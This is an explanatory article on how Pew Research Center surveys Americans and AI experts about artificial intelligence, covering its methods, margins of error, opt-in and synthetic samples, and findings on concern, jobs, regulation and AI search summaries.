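# Pew Research Center's surveys of public and expert attitudes toward AI

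## Pew Research Center and how it measures opinion on AI

Pew Research Center is a polling and research organisation in Washington, DC. It surveys people in the United States and abroad on politics, religion, science and technology, and since 2017 it has repeatedly asked Americans about automation, algorithms and artificial intelligence. Journalists, companies and legislators quote the results, usually giving only a percentage. How reliable that percentage is depends on who conducted the survey, whom they reached, and how they generalised from a few thousand interviews to more than 260 million adults.

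Pew Research Center is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, a public charity. In their own history, the Trusts date their polling to 1995, when the existing Times Mirror Center took the Pew name. In 2004, they combined that work and their other social research in the present Center, a separate nonprofit. Grants from the Trusts pay for most of the Center's work, according to its *Our Funding*, and the Center takes no policy positions. A reworded version of *Our Funding* adds that other philanthropists also contribute and that the staff choose the topics, design the research and publish the data without direction from any funder.

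The Center's neutrality matters to people who quote its figures because many polls about AI come from someone with a stake in the answer. A company that sells AI, or a group that campaigns to restrict it, can commission a poll, pick the wording and publish only the results it likes. Anyone who cites such a poll has to defend its sponsor first, which people who cite Pew mostly don't have to do. But a neutral pollster can still draw a bad sample or write a lopsided question, and it still has to choose what to ask. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (2026), the Center's Claudia Deane counts choosing topics and questions "among the most consequential things we do". The account of the Center's independence is its own, but outsiders can check the questions because the Center publishes a topline with each survey, a table of exact wordings and overall results.

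Pew Research Center first studied AI piecemeal. In a 2017 survey on automation, it asked about driverless cars, robot caregivers and hiring by computer. In 2018, it asked whether algorithms that score people are fair, and its researchers audited YouTube by following the videos the site's software recommended. In 2019, it studied what Facebook users knew about the site's algorithms and how Americans felt about facial recognition by the police. The Center began a multiyear effort on AI in 2021, according to the *Q&A* on its expert survey. *AI and Human Enhancement* followed in 2022, covering brain implants and gene editing as well as AI. The same effort has since produced the widely quoted question on whether AI makes people more concerned or more excited, and a 2025 survey of AI experts.

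### One survey from letter to percentage

Most of the Center's figures on what Americans think of AI come from the American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 adults who take its surveys regularly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a typical survey, conducted in February 2026.

Since 2018 the Center has recruited its survey panel by drawing households at random from the US Postal Service's delivery file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mailing each one a letter and a small payment. It asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that households don't choose the member who most likes taking surveys. People cannot volunteer for the panel. The Center recruits nationally about once a year, and it made an extra effort to reach Hispanic adults in 2019, Black adults in 2022 and Asian adults in 2023 because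 the panel was short of them.

For the February survey, the Center sampled 5,854 members of the panel. It included every non-Hispanic Asian member, to have enough to report on separately, and drew the rest in proportion to the adult population. SSRS, the research firm that did the interviewing, invited 60 online members on 17 February as a trial run and the other online members a day later. It sent invitations by email and in some cases text message, followed by two rounds of reminders. Members who prefer the telephone got up to six calls. Respondents received $5 to $15, depending on how hard their part of the population is to reach.

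The survey's results come from 5,119 people, or 87% of those sampled. By 23 February, 4,930 of them had answered online and 189 by telephone. Another 584 people never logged on or picked up the phone, and 144 made contact but did not finish. Researchers removed seven more for skipping very many questions or always choosing the first or last option.

The Center then weights the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the country. Each panelist starts with a base weight that reflects the odds of recruitment, so a person with half the usual chance of being recruited counts double. The Center then adjusts the weights to match population totals. The totals for age, sex, education, race and region come from a large Census Bureau survey, and those for the 2024 vote come from official results. The Center also adjusts for volunteering, because people who volunteer tend to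 answer surveys. No government agency counts party loyalty or religion, so for these, and for internet use, the Center relies on its own reference survey, which means those totals are estimates too. According to the methods statement for the newest edition (Pew Research Center, 2026), the Center divides the country into strata by neighbourhood, ethnicity and education so that the survey can reach groups that seldom reply. Finally, the Center trims the most extreme weights, because otherwise a handful of unusual respondents could move a result.

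Weighting changed the party makeup of the February sample only slightly. Democrats and people who lean Democratic made up 51% of those interviewed and 49% of the weighted sample. Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 45% both before and after weighting.

### What a 3% response rate means

The 87% response rate makes participation look higher than it was, because it leaves out everyone who declined or dropped out before February. Of the people the Center tried to recruit, 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active when the survey began. Of the members sampled for the survey, 87% answered it. Multiplying the four rates (0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87) gives what pollsters call the cumulative response rate, which is about 3.1%.

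It looks disastrous, and it need not be. Missing people distort a result only so far as they would have answered differently from those who took part:

bias = (share missing) × (average answer of those who took part − average answer of the missing)

If 50% of respondents worry about something and 50% of nonrespondents do too, there is no bias, whatever the response rate. If only 45% of nonrespondents worry, the bias is 0.97 × 5, or nearly 5 points. A low response rate therefore creates no error by itself, but it lets almost the whole difference between the two groups into the published figure. Weighting removes the part of that difference explained by age, education, party and the other targets. It can't remove differences between people who join panels and people of the same age, education and party who don't.

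People who decline to join Pew's panel may differ from its members in their views on AI. Those who distrust any organisation that asks for personal details may well refuse to join and also dislike AI, which would make Pew's figures for concern too low. Others may use AI at work all day and have no time for questionnaires, and their absence would make the figures too high. Pew weights its results by how often people use the internet, which helps a little. The size of the remaining bias is unknown, because measuring it would require answers from people who don't respond. If the bias stays the same from year to year, it cancels out in measurements of change.

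### Margins of error, and how to combine them

The margin of sampling error accounts for a different problem, which is that results vary by chance depending on who is sampled. For the February survey, it was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. If the Center repeated its sampling many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 1.6 points of the result it would get by surveying everyone the same way.

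For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin of error is 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*. With 5,119 people, that gives 1.4 points. The published margin is 1.6 because weighting counts some answers more than others, which makes the sample only as precise as a simple random sample of about 3,750. Because the margin depends on the square root of *n*, adding people reduces it slowly. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for the late June survey gives a margin of 1.8 points for 3,488 people, while Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for the May and June 2026 survey gives 1.4 points for 9,750 people, nearly three times as many.

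Margins of error are larger for subgroups. Only 723 of the February respondents were aged 18 to 29, and their margin was 4.3 points. The margin was 4.9 points for Black adults and 10 points for the 127 people who had heard nothing about AI, so almost any percentage about that last group is a rough estimate. Headlines about AI often rely on results for "young Americans", which are less precise than results for the full sample.

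To compare two figures, a reader has to combine their margins, by squaring each, adding them and taking the square root. The share of adults who have heard a lot about AI was 47% in June 2025 and 48% in February 2026. Supposing a margin of 1.6 points for both surveys, the change would have to exceed √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points, before chance stopped being a good explanation. One point falls well short, whereas the rise from 26% in December 2022 clears the bar easily. For adults under 30 the same sum, with 4.3 in place of 1.6, gives a bar of about 6 points, so a good many reported swings in youth opinion could be noise. (The formula treats the two samples as separate. Some panelists answer both surveys, which usually makes the true bar a little lower.)

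None of this covers error from the questions themselves. Before 2026, the Center opened that same question with a sentence explaining what AI is. It dropped the sentence in 2026, and the margin of error does not account for any effect of that change.

### Polls that people sign themselves up for

The panel is a probability sample, meaning that the Center picks people at random and nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. Many polls about AI use opt-in samples, made up of people who enrolled themselves online, usually for a reward. These are cheaper. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on bogus respondents, its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, grants that the two kinds of poll may agree on a broad question to all adults, such as approval of the president. Opt-in polls are less reliable for young adults and for rare beliefs and behaviours.

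Suppose 5% of a sample click "yes" to everything to finish quickly and get paid. An opinion that half the public holds will then show up as 52.5%, an error nobody will notice, but a habit that 1% of the public has will show up as about 6%, six times the true figure. Some of the most striking questions about AI, such as how many people turn to a chatbot for companionship, concern similarly small shares.

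The Center has measured how common such clicking is. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 people from November 2024 that included four questions meant to catch bogus respondents. Six per cent said they used a social media platform that doesn't exist, 9% said they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, 8% said they had served on a rare type of polar icebreaker, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% gave at least one of these answers. These respondents disproportionately claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic, probably falsely in many cases, which is how opt-in polls produce strange findings about those groups. In an earlier comparison that Mercer cites, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, against 1% to 2% in panels recruited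 at random.

Cleaning the data can help, but it can also make the problem worse. When Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap, the share of people saying yes to nearly everything fell from 7% to 1%. Matching respondents to voter records, which political pollsters favour, raised it to 12% because it excluded people who refused to give a name and address, and they were mostly honest. A separate test by Pew Research Center (2023) compared surveys with known facts such as official vote counts and measured each survey's absolute error. A survey that puts a candidate at 42% when the true share is 47%, for example, is off by 5 points. The opt-in samples were, on average, roughly twice as far off as the probability panels.

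AI makes the fraud easier. Kennedy gives the example of a person who earns $30,000 a month by running five bot accounts that each take 200 one-dollar surveys a day. A member of the American Trends Panel has one account and gets fewer than two surveys a month, so they could earn only about $22 with a bot. Random sampling doesn't guarantee quality, though. Kennedy notes that some probability polls in recent elections were far off because their pollsters had weighted them badly.

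### Asking a machine instead

Some firms now poll language models instead of people. They give a model a description of a person, ask it to answer as that person would, and add up thousands of such answers. The industry calls this method "silicon sampling" and the simulated people "digital twins".

In September 2026 the Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, in which Smith and colleagues (2026) gave AI models profiles of survey-takers, had the models answer the questions, and compared the results with those of high-quality polls of people. The questions included topical ones and tests of factual knowledge. The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. In the accompanying chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the same researchers found that the simulated respondents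 exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

This could happen if a model gives each simulated person the most likely answer for their group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another favour a rule, the model will report 100% and 0%. Many people disagree with the majority of their group, and a profile of a few dozen traits does little to identify them.

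*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports an outside test of the size of the errors. Its publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome. The system tested came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. With human respondents, a tenfold increase would cut sampling error by about two-thirds, but here the error came from the model, so adding simulated people repeated it. Questions about AI are mostly of the newer kind, on which the twins did worst.

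The Center keeps simulated respondents out of its published results. Under the rules Deane sets out, people choose the topics, interpret the data, and write and review the reports. Staff may use AI to write code, sort free-text answers into categories, help with copy-editing, and adapt finished research for social media. If AI plays a meaningful part in the research itself, the Center must disclose this in the report's methodology section.

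## What Americans say about AI, jobs and regulation

The Center's most quoted finding about AI comes from a single question. Six times since 2021, it has asked its panel whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The Center varies which of the first two answers comes first so that the order doesn't favor either. The figures below for all adults come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the topline for the June 2026 survey, and those for adults under 30 come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

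| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18 to 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern among adults as a whole happened between December 2022 and August 2023, when it went up 14 points. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is within the sampling error for a change between those two surveys, which is about 2.4 points.

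ChatGPT came out two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so many Americans first encountered chatbots, and the warnings about them, between that survey and the next. That is a plausible cause of the jump, but the surveys can't separate the effect of the product from that of the news coverage.

The 2021 survey used different wording. It opened with a sentence explaining what AI programs do, then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in daily life. This difference can't have produced the jump between December 2022 and August 2023, because the Center used identical wording in those two surveys. But the Center's usual comparison, "up from 37% in 2021", spans the change in wording. Starting from the 38% of December 2022 avoids this problem and gives almost the same result.

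The question compares concern with excitement but doesn't measure how strong either feeling is, so a person who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited gives the same answer as a person who expects a catastrophe. Enough people also choose the middle answer, equally concerned and excited, that the results can support opposite headlines. In 2026, 89% of adults were at least as concerned as excited, while 46% were at least as excited as concerned.

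### Age, gender and other countries

Among adults under 30, concern kept rising after 2023, from 42% that year to 55% in 2026, the first majority in this age group. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. The June sample included so few young adults that a one-year change of less than roughly 7 points could be sampling error. The 8-point rise in concern since 2025 is just above that threshold, and the 13-point rise since 2023 is well above it.

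Total concern didn't change even though young adults became more concerned, because concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. That fall is almost as large as the rise among young adults and is also too large to attribute to chance. Concern among those aged 65 and over barely changed (61% and 59%).

Women are more negative about AI than men. In the February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Men were about evenly split on how AI would affect their own lives (29% positive, 27% negative), but women were nearly twice as likely to expect a negative effect (33%) as a positive one (17%). Lack of contact with the technology explains little of this difference. Men's 11-point lead in chatbot use in 2024 had disappeared by 2026, though more men than women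 still use chatbots every day (27% against 20%).

Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, a larger share than in many of the 24 other countries the Center surveyed that year, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In the median country of all 25, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited and 42% felt both equally (Tech Brew, 2025).

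### Jobs

Americans were worried about machines taking jobs before ChatGPT was released. In the Center's 2017 automation survey, 72% said they were worried about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs. In its 2018 report on ten countries, large majorities in every country expected robots and computers to do much of the work people do now within 50 years.

In June 2026, 71% of U.S. adults told the Center that AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Only 5% said it will lead to more. This 7-point rise is well outside sampling error, unlike the 2-point movement in general concern. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, who went from 61% to 73% and now answer much as people aged 30 to 64 do. People aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect job losses, at 63%, even though they are the most concerned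 about AI in general. Most of them have finished working, so their concern is probably not about their own jobs.

People are much less pessimistic about their own job prospects than about the country's. For *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, Lin and Parker (2025) surveyed 5,273 employed members of the panel in October 2024. Only 32% of workers thought AI in the workplace would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, while 31% thought it would make little difference and 6% expected more opportunities. The Center did not ask this question of the 17% of workers who had heard nothing about AI at work, but counted them in the total. Leaving them out raises the 32% to about 39%, still far below the 64% of adults who had predicted fewer jobs nationally two months earlier.

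52% of workers said they felt worried about the future use of AI at work, 36% hopeful, 33% overwhelmed and 29% excited. They could choose more than one answer, and many did. Graduates were more likely than other workers to say they were worried (57% against 48%) and hopeful (44% against 30%), perhaps because more of them had heard about AI at work. At the time, 16% of workers said AI did at least some of their work. That figure is now two years old and surely too low, since 38% of employed adults were using chatbots for tasks at work by February 2026.

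An opinion survey can't show whether workers fear for the right jobs. In *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, a report for the Center, Kochhar (2023) instead used government ratings of how much each of 41 work activities matters in each occupation. He and his colleagues judged which activities AI could take over or assist, and counted the people in occupations that depended on them. By this measure, 19% of American workers had highly exposed jobs in 2022. The share was 27% among workers with at least a bachelor's degree and 12% among those whose education ended with high school.

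Lower-income workers were more pessimistic in Lin and Parker's survey, even though their jobs were rated less exposed to AI. Among them, 37% expected fewer opportunities because of AI, compared with 26% of upper-income workers. The ratings and the survey could both be right, because "exposed" covers jobs that AI makes easier as well as jobs that it eliminates, and better-paid workers may expect AI to help them. The exposure ratings also depend on what AI seemed able to do in early 2023, so they are a poor guide to which jobs are at risk now.

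People also object to AI deciding who gets a job. In *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), Rainie, Anderson and colleagues reported that 71% of 11,004 adults surveyed opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, while 7% were in favour. About two-thirds said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants alike, and only 15% thought it would be worse, so a belief that AI is biased can't fully explain the opposition. The Center surveyed people in December 2022, before the jump in general concern about AI, and opposition may well be stronger today.

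### Confidence in the government, by party

Most Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Their share rose from 62% in August 2024 to 67% in February 2026. Those with no confidence at all went from 21% to 26%, while those with "not too much" stayed at 41%. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%.

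The overall change was small, but the parties moved in opposite directions. The share of Republicans without confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. (Both groups include people who lean toward the party.) Joe Biden was president during the earlier survey and Donald Trump during the later one, which suggests that people trust the government more to regulate AI when their own party runs it.

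By March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Republicans had become more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (54% versus 36%), according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republicans' greater trust did not extend to the European Union, which only a third of them trusted to regulate AI, compared with 54% of Democrats.

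Confidence also fell a little for reasons unrelated to the change of president. Among supporters of the president's party, the share without confidence rose from 54% (Democrats in the earlier survey) to 61% (Republicans in the later one). Among supporters of the opposing party, it rose from 70% (Republicans) to 74% (Democrats). If only control of the White House mattered, both shares would have stayed the same. A majority of the president's own party lacked confidence in both surveys.

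Policy also changed with the president, so some Democrats may be reacting to what the Trump administration has done about AI rather than to who is in charge. The parties now differ in their confidence in companies too, although the companies did not change hands. Republicans and Democrats had about the same confidence in them in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or none. Perhaps Democrats now associate AI companies with the administration. One change of president is too little evidence to tell these explanations apart, and the next change of party in the White House will be a better test.

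General concern about AI follows the same pattern, but less strongly. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% to 50%, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. However, Democrats' concern had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president.

### Where changed wording breaks a series

The March 2025 result can't be read as part of a trend with the 2024 and 2026 results, because the questions differed. In March 2025 the Center asked about trust, and 47% had little or none. In the other two surveys it asked about confidence and offered a longer list of answers, and the share with little or none was 62% in 2024 and 67% in 2026. The figures therefore don't show that doubt about the government fell by 15 points and then rose by 20. Republicans and Democrats can be compared within the March survey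 because they answered the same question.

A less obvious change in wording means that Pew's 2024 and 2026 findings on AI's expected impact should not be read as a trend. In the 2024 survey behind its report on the public and experts, Pew Research Center (2025) asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years. In 2026 it asked about the impact "on society", and 40% of adults expected it to be negative and 16% positive. Someone could expect AI to be good for America but bad for society if, for example, they thought it would give the country an edge over China but make its people lonelier. The 2026 topline accordingly lists no earlier readings for this question.

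The Center reported that 33% of adults had used a chatbot in 2024 and that 49% used one in 2026, but it changed the question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked everyone "do you ever use" one. A person who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should say yes to the old question and no to the new one, which would make the rise look too small. Some people who said in 2024 that they had heard nothing about chatbots may have been using one without knowing the term, which would make the rise look too big. Neither effect is likely to account for 16 points, so use has clearly grown, but the exact amount is uncertain.

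### Using AI while wanting it to slow down

In the February 2026 survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said it was advancing too slowly. Since the first two shares add up to 112%, at least 12% of adults both use chatbots and think AI is moving too fast. Among adults under 30, that overlap is at least 27%. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, and 48% expect AI to be bad for society, a larger share than in any older group.

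A student can use a chatbot because it saves an hour, or because everyone else in the class does, and still wish, without hypocrisy, that nobody had built it. Use shows that people find a product worth using at its current price, which is often nothing, but not that they are glad it exists. Companies that cite their user numbers as proof of public approval are confusing the two. Similarly, people who say AI is moving too fast have not said that they would give it up.

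Opinion depends a lot on what the AI is doing. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 78% of adults would accept AI translating for patients, but 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Adults split almost evenly on whether such uses would make patients' health better (37%) or worse (36%). The share of adults under 30 who expected worse health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45%.

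### What people do with AI search summaries

The Center has records of both what people said and what they did for one product, the AI-written summaries that Google and other search engines now often place above the usual links. In February 2026, 60% of adults said they read these summaries, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that by August, 59% said they came across them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy notes that the increase could mean there are more summaries, more people notice them, or both.

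Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses a month of browsing records from 900 adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. The records gave the address of each page but not its contents, so researchers reran every search in April to see whether an AI summary appeared. One appeared for 18% of the searches. The researchers then looked at where people went after each search.

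People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Most adults say they read the summaries, but people clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

The gap in clicks does not by itself show that summaries discourage clicking, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 60% of searches beginning with a question word and 53% of searches of ten words or more, but only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types a shop's name wants to visit its website, while someone who asks when a war ended may leave once they see the date, even without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues,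 2026) used the same data and adjusted for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. The difference remained, although it was smaller for longer searches. The paper makes no claim about cause, because Google, not the researchers, decided which searches got a summary.

Google rejected the study in a statement that appears in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, calling the methodology flawed and the set of searches "skewed" and unrepresentative. The article adds two objections of its own. The first, that 66,000 searches are a minute fraction of the roughly 500 billion Google handles each month, is a bad argument because precision depends on the size of the sample, not on its share of the total. The second, that the study included few people, matters more because it makes results for separate age groups very rough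 (the margin of error for adults under 30 was 13.7 points).

The better objection is that Google's summaries change constantly, so a search that produced one in April may not have done so in March, and the researchers must have put some searches in the wrong group. But if those mistakes were unrelated to whether people clicked, they would have made the two groups look more alike, and the true gap would be larger than the one the Center published.

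A later experiment avoids most of these problems. Agarwal (2026) describes a study that used a browser extension to remove the summaries for a randomly chosen group of users. Over 1,000 people took part for two weeks in early 2026, according to the researchers' account in ProMarket. When a summary appeared, it cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. The raw gap in the Center's data, 8% with a summary against 15% without, is a reduction of about 47%. The studies cover different people and years, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the summaries caused most of the Center's gap and that the kinds of searches that trigger them accounted for a smaller part.

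In a broader defence of Google, Reid (2025), who runs its search business, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year and that people were searching more. Enough extra searches could keep total clicks stable even if each search with a summary yields fewer. But Reid published no figures to check, and in the experiment people searched no more often with the summaries than without them.

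## What AI experts told Pew

In 2024 Pew Research Center asked the public and people who work on AI many of the same questions about the technology. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 adults from the American Trends Panel, surveyed in August, with those of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, who replied between 14 August and 31 October. The Center also interviewed 30 of the experts at length. The report's best-known result is that the experts were far more hopeful than the public. The significance of that contrast depends on who counted as an expert and which experts replied.

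### Finding a thousand experts

Because no register of AI experts exists, the Center worked with three outside advisers to choose 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024, and listed everyone who had presented or published at them. The conferences included NeurIPS, a very large meeting for machine-learning research, as well as one on fairness and accountability, several trade shows, and meetings on AI in government. Researchers removed people who lived outside the United States, checking LinkedIn and personal websites when they were unsure. This left 8,377 people. The researchers found email addresses for 7,933 and invited all of them to take the survey.

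The first 600 invitations, sent in August, brought in very few replies. The Center waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation, and tested offering a $25 gift card to a random half of 400 people. It then offered the card to everyone, opened the full survey on 3 October and sent three reminders. 1,013 people completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

The Center weights its surveys of the public to match census figures, but there is no census of AI experts. Nobody knows what share of them are women or work for companies, so the Center gave every expert's answer equal weight and warned that the results represent only the experts who replied. It still published a margin of error of 3.1 points, which is the margin for a random sample of 1,013, although it had invited every expert it could reach rather than drawing a random sample. The main risk of error comes from the 88%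 who didn't answer.

### Where experts and the public disagree

| Share who said that... | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years will be negative | 15% | 35% |
| More AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
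| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make humans more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

The gap on personal benefit is among the largest in the table and the least informative. Most of these experts earn their living from AI or are training to, so they naturally expect to gain from it. Their answer is weak evidence about whether people who work outside AI, such as bus drivers, will gain too.

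The public and the experts differed most over AI's benefits. Experts were far more likely to expect AI to have a good effect on medical care (84% against 44%) and the economy (69% against 21%), and 45% of the public thought AI was not too likely, or not at all likely, to make people more productive in the next 20 years. Much of the public's pessimism is doubt that AI will deliver what its makers promise. The public was also more worried about job loss, with 56% of adults and 25% of experts extremely or very concerned. On several other harms, the two groups hardly differed. They were equally concerned about bias in AI's decisions (55% each), and experts were slightly more concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%). Only about one in ten in each group thought AI would be good for elections.

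Forecasts show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel on which experts and members of the public predict specific AI milestones. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the public's forecasts agreed with the experts' only 9% of the time. When they disagreed, the public usually expected slower progress.

On jobs, the experts were less pessimistic overall, with 19% expecting more jobs and 33% expecting little difference. Yet they weren't consistently less pessimistic about particular occupations. In both groups 73% expected fewer cashiers, and about six in ten expected fewer journalists. Half the experts expected fewer software engineers, which is a prediction about their own colleagues. For truck drivers the usual pattern reversed, with 62% of experts and only 33% of the public expecting fewer jobs. The likely reason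 is that 51% of experts thought AI already drove better than professional drivers, and 19% of the public agreed. (Each person answered for only half of the occupations, so these figures are rougher than the overall ones.)

The two groups may also have understood the term "artificial intelligence" differently. In the survey, 79% of experts said people in the US interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults thought they themselves did so that often. Experts will probably count the software that filters spam, ranks a news feed or flags a suspicious card payment, while many other people may think first of chatbots, which two-thirds of adults had never used. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from experts picturing a wider and more familiar set of tools, though the survey can't show how much.

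### Control and regulation

Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The similarity is a little misleading because 26% of the public weren't sure, compared with 4% of experts. Among people who gave an opinion, about three-quarters of the public wanted more control, compared with six in ten experts.

The question on regulation asked whether people were more concerned that the US government would "go too far regulating its use" or "not go far enough". The topline gives these results:

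| More concerned that the government will... | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Not go far enough regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Go too far regulating AI | 28% | 21% |
| Not sure | 16% | 21% |

The text of the report's second chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), swaps the two "not sure" figures, so the topline is the better source for quoting them.

Majorities of both the experts and the public worried more about too little regulation of AI than too much. This agreement matters because people who work in an industry might be expected to resist regulation of it. Majorities of Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) also worried more about too little regulation. But respondents were asked only which of the two worried them more, not about any particular law or its drawbacks, so a person who wants labels on AI-made pictures and a person who wants to halt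 AI development give the same answer. The result also depends on who asks the question and how. Stanford HAI reports another national figure, in which 41% of Americans said federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far, so too little regulation was still the more common concern but not the majority view.

Although many experts wanted more regulation of AI, 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, and 55% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. One university researcher told the interviewers that members of Congress holding hearings on AI didn't seem to understand it at all, but the researcher still thought regulation was very important.

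### Who the experts were

The typical AI expert in this survey was a young man at a university rather than a senior scientist or the head of a laboratory. Men made up 74% of the sample and women 21%. Four in ten were students, and the same share were under 30. Universities employed 66% and private companies 21%. Half had worked on or studied AI for five to ten years, and only one in ten for 20 years or more. Half were Asian, 32% were White, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black.

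The way the Center built its list probably explains much of this. A research conference lists every author of every paper, including graduate students, while a trade show lists only its speakers, so a few large academic meetings can supply most of the names. The Center also conducted 30 interviews, partly because the survey had too few Black and Hispanic experts to report on separately. It chose roughly equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts to interview, and nearly equal numbers of men and women. The interviews can show what reasons experts give, but not how common those reasons are.

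Does the makeup of the sample account for its optimism? For gender, this is easy to check. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If the sample had been half men and half women, the result would have been

0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 36% = 49.5%

or about 50% instead of 56%. The gap with the public would shrink from 39 points to about 33. Even a sample made up entirely of women would have come out at 36%, about double the public's 17% and well above the 22% of men in the general public. Changing the mix of employers would push the figure up, if anything, since 63% of experts in companies were positive and 55% of those in universities.

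Other results are less robust, such as the finding that most experts lack confidence in AI companies. It depends on the large number of academics surveyed, 60% of whom had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of experts who worked for companies. If the two groups were weighted equally, the figure would be about 50%, no longer a majority.

As in the Center's surveys of the public, reweighting cannot fully correct for who chose to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how this bias might arise in a different survey of AI researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation to that survey. She suspected that such surveys attract people who are eager to be heard and junior people who get less email. Pew's sample included many students, which fits her suspicion, but the list of people invited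 could also have included many students.

It is possible to work out how different the silent experts would have to be to overturn the result. About 12% of the list replied, and 56% of them were positive. For the whole list to be only as positive as the public, at 17%, just 12% of the people who didn't reply could be positive:

0.12 × 56% + 0.88 × 12% ≈ 17%

That is unlikely among people who have chosen to work on AI. But the positive share of the whole list would fall below 50% if the people who didn't reply were only about 7 points less positive than those who did, which is quite plausible. So the survey is good evidence that experts of this kind are more optimistic than the public, but weak evidence that most of them are optimists.

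### Other surveys of AI researchers

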